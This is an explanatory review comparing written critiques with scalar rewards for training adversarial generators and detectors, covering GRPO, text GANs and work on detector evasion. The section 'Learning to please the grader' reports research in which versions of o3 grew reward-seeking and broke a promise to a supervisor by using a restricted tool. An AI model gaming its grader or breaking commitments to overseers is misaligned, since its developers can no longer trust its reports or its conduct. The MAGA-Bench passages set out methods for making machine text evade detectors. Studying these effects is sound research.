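# Natural-language critiques versus scalar rewards for training adversarial generators and detectors

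## What a score and a written critique tell a model in training

Developers train a language model partly by judging its outputs and feeding the judgements back to it. A judgement can be a number, called a scalar reward or score, or a critique, which explains in words what is wrong with an output, why, or how to change it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, has mostly used scores. Critiques have become a serious alternative because language models can now write them and act on them. The choice between the two is most direct in adversarial training, where one model writes fakes and another learns to detect them.

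Take an invented case. A genuine report reads: "The ferry company cancelled Tuesday's sailings and has not given a reason." A model rewrites it as: "The ferry company cancelled Tuesday's sailings after an inspector found a crack in the hull." A second model catches the fake. The first could then get either of these replies:

- Probability genuine: 0.12.
- The crack in the hull is the suspicious claim. No other report gives a cause, and the inspector has no name. Leave the cause open, or attribute it to an official whom a reader could look up.

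The score is enough to rank this draft below one that got 0.30, but it doesn't show that the problem was the crack rather than the ferry or the Tuesday. The critique identifies the problem and suggests a fix, but it doesn't indicate whether the fix would raise the probability to 0.2 or to 0.9. It could also be wrong about why the detector reacted.

The generator is the model that writes the fakes, and the detector is the model that separates them from genuine items. The critic is the model that writes the note, which can be the detector, a separate model, or the generator reviewing its own work. (In older reinforcement learning, a "critic" is a network that only predicts scores.) A policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy, such as the ferry sentence.

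### The adversarial loop

The contest runs in rounds. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, built such a loop for fake news. In each of five rounds their generator rewrote the same 500 real articles, altering facts while keeping the tone of a news report. The detector then trained on the 500 fakes together with 500 newly sampled real articles. For each article it outputs $p$, the probability that the article is real, and training lowers the loss

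$$L = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a real article and 0 for a fake. A fake that the detector rates at 0.12 adds only about 0.13 to this sum. A fake rated at 0.6 adds about 0.92, so the fakes that got through push hardest on the detector's weights. The generator then adapts to the detector's reactions, writes a new batch, and the detector trains again.

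The detector can learn from labels alone, as any classifier does, because the training program records which articles came from the generator. The generator has no single correct fake to copy, so it has to learn from the detector's response to its articles. The choice between scores and critiques therefore mostly affects the generator. The detector benefits indirectly if better feedback leads the generator to produce fakes that are more useful for training.

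Researchers often grade detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random genuine item above a random fake (Google's tutorial page *Classification*). Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

### How a score changes the weights

Most machine learning programs trace an error back through every calculation that led to it and adjust the weights along the way. This doesn't work for generated text, because a generator samples its words one at a time and the error cannot pass back through a random draw. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a text generator against a detector using a policy gradient, which needs only a score from the detector.

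Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the policy gradient as the direction to move the weights to make an output more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the output was.

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the output and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives to $y$. The number $\Psi$ makes the output more likely if it is positive and less likely if negative.

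The formula comes from a short calculation. The policy's average reward on a prompt is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$, where $R(y)$ is the reward for output $y$. Only the probabilities depend on the weights $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, this is the average of $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's outputs, which can be estimated by sampling. The calculation never differentiates $R$, so the reward can come from a detector, a software test or a person with a rating sheet.

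If the detector's raw probability is used as $\Psi$, the update makes the caught ferry story *more* likely, because its score of 0.12 is positive. Drafts with higher scores get a larger push, so they end up favored over many samples, but over a handful the noise can easily hide the difference. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score, which reduces the noise. The update stays the same on average because the probabilities must sum to one. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better than usual the output was.

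Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy answers the same prompt $G$ times, and the group's own average score is the baseline:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose the generator writes four drafts of the ferry story. One gets past the detector and scores 1, and the other three score 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful draft has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed draft has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the successful draft more likely and the failed drafts less likely.

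Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that the same advantage applies to every word of a draft. If a failed draft had a convincing first half and a clumsy ending, the update makes both less likely. Training assigns credit to the right parts only over many drafts, as convincing openings turn up in successes as well as failures.

The original GRPO has one more step, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example that is about 0.43, and the advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that this division biases the training and proposed dropping it, and Hübotter and colleagues use the undivided form as well. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly what is at stake. When $k$ of $G$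 attempts succeed, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The update always points from the average failure towards the average success. Its strength is $\sigma$ when the advantages are divided by $\sigma$, and $\sigma^2$ when they aren't. Since $\sigma$ is below one and is smallest when nearly all attempts in a group fail or nearly all pass, squaring it weakens the updates from those groups most. The original GRPO, which does divide, therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always passes.

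### Groups with identical scores

Either way, $\sigma$ is zero when all the scores agree. If all four ferry stories fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0 and the weights do not move. Four successes have the same effect. With a success rate of $p$ per attempt, Bay and Yearick put the chance of such a silent group at

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

This problem is severe for a generator facing a strong detector. If 1% of its fakes get through, a group of eight fails completely with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%. A group of 64 would need eight times as many drafts and still fail completely about 53% of the time. The problem shrinks quickly once the policy has some success. *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a group of 16 fails completely 18.5% of the time at a success rate of 10%, but only 0.33% of the time at 30%.

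Measurements outside the adversarial setting suggest that groups of attempts often yield no update. Bay and Yearick used another team's records of how often a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved each of 215,608 mathematics problems in 64 attempts. At the common group size of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no update. With groups of 64, the figure was still 17%, partly because the model solved some problems every time and others never.

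He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found the same failure in 28–45% of training batches in their mathematics runs. Across 245 runs, how often it happened early in training accounted for about 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Difficulty probably explains part of that link, since the runs differed in model size and in how hard the problems were, and a weak model on hard problems will both stall and finish with low accuracy. There is better evidence that the stalls themselves do harm, because accuracy rose by four to six percentage points when the researchers broke the ties by mixing invented scores into the group average. When every draft in a group fails, though, this method makes each one less likely with equal weight, so the model doesn't learn which draft came closest.

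Hard prompts contribute to the fewest updates. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the steps on which a prompt contributed to the update in training runs with groups of eight. Hard prompts averaged 2.14 such steps per run and easy ones 5.26. When a hard prompt did contribute, dividing by the standard deviation scaled its update up slightly more than an easy prompt's, so the shortage was in how often hard prompts contributed, not in the size of their updates.

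These figures all come from pass-or-fail scoring. A detector that returns a probability will rarely produce an exact tie. Four caught fakes might score 0.12, 0.09, 0.15 and 0.10, which leaves some signal, though it may not be very useful. The undivided advantages run from −0.025 to 0.035, which hardly moves the weights. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the largest to about 1.5, close to the advantage of the one real success in the earlier example, even though the detector caught all four drafts and a gap of a few hundredths may be noise.

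Another remedy is to discard groups whose scores are all the same and keep sampling until a group contains both successes and failures. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, this gave the fastest learning but required 3.5 times as many samples. It doesn't help with prompts on which the policy never succeeds. A critic can still give feedback on those prompts because it doesn't need a success for comparison. If eight fakes are all caught, the critic can write a note on a particular claim in each draft, and the generator can learn from those notes if they are sound.

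### Where a critique can act

The standard use of a score in training is to multiply a weight update. A critique can enter at several points, and its effect depends heavily on which. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, sorts the field by when the words take effect and what they modify. Apart from language that only defines the task, it distinguishes feedback given when the model is used from feedback given in training. Feedback during use improves the current attempt without changing the model, while feedback in training changes the weights and therefore all later behaviour. Feedback stored outside the model falls between the two.

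The simplest method is to paste the critique into the prompt and ask for another draft, called a refinement. This affects only that attempt. The model now samples from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, f)$ instead of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $f$ is the feedback and the parameters $\theta$ are unchanged. It might rewrite the ferry story with a named official in place of the inspector, but if the next prompt doesn't include the critique, the model is as likely as before to invent an anonymous inspector. Ma and colleagues use this method when they add a structured note on a detected fake, which they call verbal adversarial feedback, to the generator's prompt for the following round.

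A developer or another model can turn a critique into a standing instruction, such as "do not attribute a cause to an unnamed official", and add it to the prompt for every later task. An agent can also keep a file of lessons and look up the relevant ones. Tayal and colleagues describe systems that store the raw feedback, systems that extract rules from paired successes and failures, and one that accumulates working pieces of code. None of these systems change the model's weights, but what they store still affects later attempts.

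Poor memories also propagate errors, according to the survey, and old ones mislead when conditions change. In an adversarial loop, conditions change every round because the detector retrains, so a lesson about what the detector flagged in round two may be useless by round four.

A weight update is made of numbers, so the training method has to convert the written critique into numbers, and methods differ in how much of the critique they preserve. At one end of the range that Tayal and colleagues describe, the model trains on the task, the critique and the corrected output together. This keeps the whole critique, but the model may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones. Other methods use the critique only to decide which outputs are good enough to train on, or reduce the judgement to a score for each reasoning step. At the other end, a judgement that one answer is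 better than another because it handles an unusual case is reduced to a preference for that answer, without the reason.

A method can therefore start from a critique and end up training on something very like a score. If it does well, that is weak evidence that the words helped, since a plain score might have worked equally well. Hübotter and colleagues try to keep more of the content through self-distillation, which trains the model to make the same predictions without the feedback as it makes with it. Each word then gets its own positive or negative advantage. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of training only on groups in which every attempt failed, where GRPO provides no training signal, although their model sees the correct solution instead of a critique.

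One piece of feedback can also affect a model at more than one stage. Tayal and colleagues give the example of an agent that repairs software. It writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Later, its developers collect the failed and successful attempts and use them to fine-tune the model. The model reads the full error message during the repair, but the fine-tuning data may keep only a label for which attempt passed.

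## The case for training against a detector's score

A score omits the reasons behind a judgement, but developers who train on scores accept this because a score gives training a definite goal and a well-understood way to move towards it. Scores are also easy to get when training an adversarial generator, since the detector produces one for every draft.

### What one number can express

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the broadest argument for scores. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected total of a single reward over time. If he is right, a well-chosen score can capture any aim that a critique can express. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that one number can represent a weighted mix of objectives, a trade-off between now and later, or an attitude to risk. *Scalar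 reward is not enough* (2021), written in reply, disputes their view that methods with several separate objectives suit only special cases.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions a goal must meet for Sutton's claim to hold, without confirming or refuting the claim. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws attention to two restrictions. It must be possible to rank any two outcomes, and there must be a rate of exchange between any two things of value.

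The contest between a generator and a detector comes close to meeting these conditions. The generator's text has to pass as genuine, and the detector's probability ranks any two drafts. Extra requirements make this harder. A fake ferry story has to be false as well as convincing, or the generator could win by copying the real report. A developer can prevent that by giving true stories a score of zero. If the story should also be readable and keep to the original length, someone has to decide how to weigh those qualities against deceiving the detector.

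Developers can plot a detector's score during training, use it to compare two methods and see when progress stops. They can't average written critiques in the same way. As de Masson d'Autume and colleagues explain, the policy gradient is noisy but unbiased, so on average its updates point in the direction that raises the expected score. Methods that replace the sampling of words with a smooth approximation are less noisy but biased. The training program uses a score by multiplying the update by it, which requires no interpretation. A generator that revises its draft from a critique may misread or ignore the critique, so its revisions aren't guaranteed to improve the score even on average.

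A detector's score can also carry more information than it seems to. Let $p^*(x)$ be the probability that the real source produces a text $x$, and $p_\theta(x)$ the probability that the generator does. If a detector sees equal numbers of real and fake texts, its best output $D$ for $x$ is the one that maximizes

$$p^*(x)\log D + p_\theta(x)\log(1-D)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $D = p^*/(p^*+p_\theta)$, and therefore

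$$\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

A score of 0.12 from such a detector would mean that the generator writes this text about seven times as often as the real source does. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues recall what happens if this ratio serves as the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

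The generator's own probability cancels, so the right-hand side is maximum-likelihood training, the standard way to train a language model, which makes each real text more probable. In principle, then, a generator can learn from one number per draft everything it would learn from the real texts directly.

In practice no detector is perfect, and the average on the left is very hard to estimate because an untrained generator almost never writes a sentence that a real source would. Nearly all its drafts have a ratio close to zero, so the update depends on rare successes that a batch of a few hundred drafts probably won't contain.

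### What happened to text GANs

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) worked well for images, where the error can pass back from the detector through the pixels to the generator. In text, sampling words blocks that path, so *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used the detector's score as a reward and trained the generator by policy gradient.

Their detector could judge only complete texts, which left open how good each word was. SeqGAN estimates this by Monte Carlo search: it stops at a word, lets the generator finish the text several times at random, and has the detector score the results. *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey, writes the reward for the word at position $t$ as

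$$R_t = \mathbb{E}\left[D(s)\right]$$

where the average runs over the complete texts $s$ that the generator might produce from that point. A word that usually leads to detection gets a low reward even if the finished draft happened to get through.

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, applied the idea to conversation. If someone asks "what's your name" and the model replies "I don't know", the first word should be penalized less than the other two, since "I" could also begin "I am John". Their Monte Carlo version finished each partial reply five times, so a 20-word reply required 100 complete samples. They also trained a detector to score partial replies directly, which was much faster but made it less accurate.

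Even with a reward for each word, training broke down after a few hours. Li and colleagues traced the failure to moments when the generator got slightly worse and the detector became very good at catching it. Every reply then got a low score, which discouraged what the generator was writing but didn't show it what to write instead, and it had almost no chance of finding a good reply at random. To remedy this, they mixed in human replies with a fixed positive reward, which amounts to alternating adversarial training with maximum-likelihood training.

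The mixture improved conversation. Human judges compared its replies with those of an earlier system that reranked candidate replies. In single exchanges, they preferred the new replies 62% of the time and the older system's 18% of the time. In longer conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. The same method gave no clear improvement in machine translation. Li and colleagues suspect that adversarial training helps most where many different outputs would be acceptable.

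Their tests also show that a detector can be a poor guide. A newly trained detector mistook only about 10% of the adversarial model's replies for human ones, but 37% of those from an ordinary model that picked its words at random according to their probabilities. The ordinary model's replies were sometimes incoherent or ungrammatical, so a generator that learned only from that detector could have scored well by becoming less coherent.

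Noise in the updates was a further problem, because halving it takes four times as many drafts.

The score also rates each draft on its own, so it does not directly reward variety. If one sentence about a cancelled ferry fools the detector, the generator can raise its average score by repeating that sentence, a failure known as mode collapse. A perfect detector would prevent this by lowering a text's score as the generator wrote it more often, but a real detector's scores change only when it is next retrained, and by then the generator may be repeating a different sentence.

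*Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) tested whether adversarial training improves text generation. Any text generator can trade variety for quality by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how closely it keeps to its most probable words. The study compared models on both quality and variety across a range of temperatures. Models trained by maximum likelihood reliably beat the GANs, on synthetic data and on longer texts. Lowering the temperature of a maximum-likelihood model was enough to produce the best samples.

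Most of those GANs had started from a maximum-likelihood model and moved only a little way from it, so it was still unclear what a detector's score could teach by itself. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues answered this in 2019 with ScratchGAN, which had no such start. Their detector scored every word as it appeared:

$$r_t = 2D(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) - 1$$

The reward for each word ranges from −1, if the detector rates it as certainly fake, to 1, if it rates it as certainly real. An early draft can therefore get some reward for a plausible opening even if the whole sentence is unconvincing. Very large batches reduced the noise and gave the largest single gain. The researchers also took steps to keep the detector from memorizing its training data. In 50 repeated runs, training never diverged or collapsed.

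ScratchGAN roughly matched maximum-likelihood training, with slightly better overall coherence and worse local grammar. On news sentences its perplexity was 154, against 42 for the maximum-likelihood model and 5,725 for random guessing. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The maximum-likelihood model has an advantage on this measure because it is trained to minimize it, but the gap is still large. A detector's scores could teach a model to write from scratch, but the results gave little reason to prefer this method to ordinary training on real text.

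Defenders of scores can point out that the remedies in this history were numerical. Rewards for single words eased the credit problem without written critiques. The generators were also small networks that had to learn grammar and deception at once. A current language model already writes fluent sentences, so its score can reflect the remaining features that let a detector identify its text.

### Adversarial scores with current models

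*MAGA-Bench* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to make machine-written text harder to recognize. It trained open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with GRPO. The reward was one minus a detector's estimate of the probability that a text was machine-written. The detector was RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that researchers often train as a classifier. The generator and detector trained in turns, each for a full pass over the data.

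In its plain form, this loop had almost no effect. Across four kinds of text, from encyclopedia articles to product reviews, training changed ROC-AUC by at most 0.7 points. The detector had become too good, classifying 99.4% of texts in a held-out sample correctly. It gave 98.6% of the machine-written texts in its training data a machine probability above 0.98, which left rewards close to zero. Song and colleagues call this reward overfitting.

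Small rewards can't be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues used the original GRPO, whose division step enlarges even tiny differences between drafts. More likely, those differences were of little use. They cite earlier findings that RoBERTa relies on incidental features such as text length when the real and fake examples come from the same narrow sources, and a generator trained on such a detector's score learns nothing about writing like a person.

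As a remedy, they split the generators and the kinds of text into two groups, trained a detector on each, and used each detector to score the other group's texts. One group contained encyclopedia articles, news and scientific abstracts, and the other contained forum posts, reviews and answers to questions. Learned quirks of product reviews don't help a detector score an encyclopedia article, so its scores have to rest on more general differences between human and machine writing. In tests of different pairings, the gains were larger when the two kinds of text were less alike.

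To measure the result, Song and colleagues ran twelve existing detectors on the new texts, where a lower ROC-AUC means the texts are harder to detect. They also trained a new RoBERTa detector on those texts and tested it on four outside datasets. For comparison, they tried three methods that don't change the model's weights: assigning the model a role such as a teacher, having another model expand the prompt, and having the model criticize and rewrite its own draft once.

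| Method | Fall in existing detectors' ROC-AUC (points) | Gain for the new detector (points) | Hours to build the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with swapped detectors | 3.49 | 2.11 | 558 |
| Role in the prompt | 4.97 | 2.48 | 29 |
| Expanded prompt | 3.31 | 1.96 | 31 |
| One round of self-critique | 5.08 | 2.93 | 108 |
| All four together | 8.13 | 4.60 | 655 |

The overall fall in ROC-AUC looks small for 558 hours of training on eight graphics processors because half of the 72,000 machine-written texts came from commercial models, which Song and colleagues couldn't train, so those texts stayed the same. ROC-AUC is an average over the fakes, so the fall on the texts that the trained models wrote must have been about twice as large, or seven points. Per text affected, training against the score lowered ROC-AUC more than self-critique did. Training also happens only once,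 while self-critique roughly quadruples the time for every new text.

The methods partly overlap. In an experiment with a tenth of the data, all four methods together lowered the existing detectors' ROC-AUC by 7.70 points, and leaving out the adversarial training reduced the drop to 6.79. In a version that swapped detectors only between models, the gain levelled off after three rounds, and a fourth made the new detector worse.

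In *MAGA-Bench*, several models kept adding introductory remarks to their texts even though the prompt told them not to. Adversarial training made these remarks less common. The evidence is a handful of examples that the researchers read by hand, but it suggests that a score can correct behaviour that a written instruction had failed to change.

Games with planted errors make it harder for a detector to win on incidental features. In *SPC* (2025), several language models first write step-by-step solutions to problems. A "sneaky generator" then takes one randomly chosen step and rewrites it so that it contains a subtle mistake. Only steps that really are wrong go on to the critic, which has to find the fault. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1:

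$$R_{\text{sneaky}} = -R_{\text{critic}} = \pm 1$$

Because the program can verify that the step is wrong, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the critique. The critic writes its analysis in words but is trained on a single number. The generator also learns which kinds of mistake escape notice, without any explanation of why. This works because the task has a checkable answer, but no such check exists for whether a news story sounds genuine.

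Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions, a task without a checkable answer. To build the detector, they set it against a generator that wrote bad greetings that were hard to tell from good ones. The detector, a language model with written principles for judging greetings, labelled each one 1 for good or 0 for bad. When it made a mistake, a third model, the reflector, diagnosed the error and gave the detector written advice, such as to give more weight to emotional flatness. The 7-billion-parameter model, which was separate from the generator, received only the detector's 0 or 1, as its reward in GRPO.

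Human experts rated 57.6% of the small model's greetings for common occasions as excellent before training and 95.0% afterwards. For less common occasions, such as a new car, the share rose from 53.8% to 92.4%. Fine-tuning on examples, without any reward, reached 90.0% for common occasions and 86.2% for less common ones. On a balanced test set, the detector recognized 97.7% of the good greetings, but its precision of 78.5% implies that it passed about 27% of the bad ones. This fairly crude yes-or-no signal was still enough to improve the model, at least for short texts and a model that often succeeded from the start.

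Wei and colleagues also trained a conventional reward model on 7,896 pairs of better and worse greetings. When they used its scores to train the small model without fine-tuning that model first, training failed to converge. After fine-tuning, the same reward model brought the human ratings to 94.6% and 91.2%. Whether a score works therefore depends heavily on its source and on how good the model already is.

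### Learning to please the grader

A model trained on a score may learn to satisfy whatever produces the score instead of doing what its developers wanted. The greetings study showed little sign of this. The detector rated 96.6% and 93.4% of the trained model's greetings as excellent, within two points of the human experts. The concern is greater for larger models that are trained for longer.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests directly for reward-seeking, which it defines as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Asking a model outright is unreliable too, since it may recognize the question as a test.

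The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents the grader $G$ preferred some feature $f$, such as a certain way of writing a loop in code, and the developer $D$ preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure is the difference in how often the copies show the feature:

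$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model follows its grader's preference over its developer's. The conflict between the two matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the developer's too. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

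They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, developers and a fictional EU law against one another, with no grader involved, so training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

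The clearest result comes from a test of honesty, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought would earn reward.

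This is strong evidence that reward-seeking grew during that run, but it comes from a single model family, mostly on programming tasks, before the safety training that a released model would get. Pleasing the grader was also a side effect in that setting, whereas an adversarial generator is trained to fool its detector. The danger for such a generator is a gap between what the detector reacts to and what the developers want from the fakes. Retraining the detector each round can narrow that gap, as can swapping detectors, which Song and colleagues did. Neither would stop a generator's tendency to please graders from carrying over to other tasks.

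Højmark and colleagues didn't train any model on critiques, so their results can't show that critiques would have worked better than scores. Defenders of scores argue that a model can learn to please a critic just as it learns to please a grader, and that a critique states outright the preferences that o3 had to infer.

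## The case that critiques carry more information than scores

A detector that only passes or fails a draft has two possible replies. Such a reply carries at most one bit of information on average, and less if the generator could have guessed the verdict. If a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail score carries an average of one bit when half of the attempts succeed, but only about 0.08 bits when 1% do. At that rate, a failure carries 0.014 bits because it was almost certain, while a success carries 6.6 bits but takes the generator a hundred drafts on average.

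A critique can carry far more information than a score. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each new token (a word or part of one) gives a well-trained model about three bits, since the model can already predict much of the text from context. At that rate, the 37-word critique of the ferry story would carry more than 100 bits. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places such feedback between a score and a full demonstration. It can locate an error or suggest a fix, and it takes less work than writing out the right answer.

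Converting a critique into a score discards most of the information in it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers, one correct but repetitive and the other compact but full of typos. Both might get 0.8, and no one could tell from the score which needs cutting and which needs proofreading.

### Bits that bear on the task

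Some evidence suggests that models absorb little information when trained on scores. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the scores could provide at most about 320,000 bits. The researchers then froze the model and trained only a small add-on with 3 million parameters, which learned as well as the full model did. This result fits the counting argument, but it also shows that a model can improve substantially from very few bits.

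The bit count is only an upper limit, as Oxford AIGI warns, and a model may learn much less than it receives. Most of the 100 bits in the ferry critique are phrasing. If the story makes eight claims, picking out the suspicious one takes three bits. That is still far more than 0.08 bits, but the other 97 don't help if the critic picks the wrong claim.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, uses this point to defend scores. It argues that a reward carries few bits, but all of them concern success at the task. Ordinary training on text supplies far more bits, but most of them concern incidental wording and act as noise. The essay uses this difference to explain why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. It doesn't discuss critiques, but the argument would apply to a model that learned a critique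 by predicting it word by word.

The number of bits in feedback also doesn't measure how much improvement the feedback produces. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing among eight finished training runs conveys at most three bits about whatever guided the choice, but points out that a single bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one. Information can also arrive in a form that the learner can't use, a premise that *Verification with Transfer* (2026) takes from earlier work. For example, a critique in a language that the generator can't read has as many bits as its translation.

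A score can carry more than one bit. A detector's probability, rounded to two decimal places, has 101 possible values, so it could carry up to 6.7 bits. Oxford AIGI doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a more fine-grained reward. The comparison between critiques and scores therefore depends on how much each narrows down what the learner should do next.

### A theory of learning from words

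*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory around that question. In each round, a learner takes an action $a$, such as submitting a draft, and gets feedback $o$ in words. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it and has to find high-reward actions from the words alone.

To do so, it considers hypotheses $\eta$, each of which describes the problem completely enough to determine the reward $r_\eta(a)$ and the feedback for every action $a$. "The detector rejects any cause that comes from an unnamed person" would be the start of a hypothesis about the ferry story.

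A hypothesis verifier then compares each hypothesis with the feedback and returns a loss $\ell(a,o,\eta)$, which is 0 if they are consistent and up to 1 if they aren't. A loss of 0 means only that nothing so far contradicts the hypothesis. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If a player guesses heads and hears "match", the verifier rules out 0. If the player hears "miss", all three chances remain possible. If the reply added that the coin seems to favour tails, the verifier would rule out 0.5.

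Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of such a problem by its transfer eluder dimension. This is roughly the longest run of attempts in which each reward could still surprise a learner who has understood all the feedback so far. Informative feedback makes the run short.

The exact definition compares pairs of hypotheses. Suppose that $\eta'$ is true, and let $m_i(\eta,\eta')$ be the misfit of $\eta$ on an action $a_i$. This is the average verifier loss of $\eta$ on the feedback that $a_i$ would get, minus the lowest average loss that any hypothesis could have there. An action $a$ is $\epsilon$-transfer dependent on earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if every pair $\eta,\eta'$ that satisfies

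$$m_1(\eta,\eta')+\dots+m_n(\eta,\eta')\le\epsilon^2$$

also satisfies $|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon$. The sum shows how badly $\eta$ explains feedback that $\eta'$ produced. If it is small, the feedback hasn't told the two apart. If all such pairs still agree about the reward of $a$, then $a$ holds no surprise. Otherwise $a$ is independent of the earlier actions. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is $\epsilon'$-transfer independent of those before it, for some $\epsilon'\ge\epsilon$.

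The name comes from the eluder dimension, an older measure for learners who see their rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that the new measure is never larger than the old one, up to a constant scaling of the loss, if the feedback is "discriminative", meaning that whenever two hypotheses assign different rewards to an action, the feedback on that action can reveal the difference. A critique that comes with an accurate score meets this condition. The ferry critique alone might not, since it gives no probability. The guarantee that critiques are no worse than scores is therefore safest when the learner gets both.

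*Critique-GRPO* (2025), which introduces a training method that combines critiques with scores, relies on the same result and argues that a critique provides strictly more information than a pass-or-fail reward. That is true only if the critique reliably indicates whether the answer passed.

### Five steps with ten options each

Xu and colleagues use a puzzle to show how large the advantage can be. A learner has to find a hidden sequence of $L$ reasoning steps, with $n$ options for each, and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The table below shows how their measure scales, leaving out constants. Its last column gives the most attempts a systematic learner would need with five steps and ten options per step.

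| Feedback after a failed attempt | Scaling | Value for $n=10$, $L=5$ | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | $n^L$ | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Position of the first error | $nL$ | 50 | 46 |
| Correction of the first error | $L$ | 5 | 6 |
| Full demonstration | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a learner must get five steps right in sequence, and each step has one right option and nine wrong ones. If the feedback is only pass or fail, the learner has to try whole sequences one by one, about 50,000 on average. If the feedback gives the position of the first error, say step three, the learner knows that steps one and two are right and that its choice at step three is wrong. It can then fail at most nine times per step, or 45 times in total. If the feedback also gives the right option, the learner fails at most once per step, or five times in total.

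A reply that gives the position of the first error among five steps, or reports no error, carries at most 2.6 bits, while a pass-or-fail reply carries at most one. This small difference cuts the longest search about 2,000-fold because it allows the learner to solve one step at a time.

The position of an error is also a number, so the puzzle doesn't show that feedback has to be in words. A score that counts the correct steps would work nearly as well. The learner could change one step at a time, keep any change that raised the count, and finish within 46 attempts. The exponential gap in the puzzle comes from whether the feedback gives credit for partial progress.

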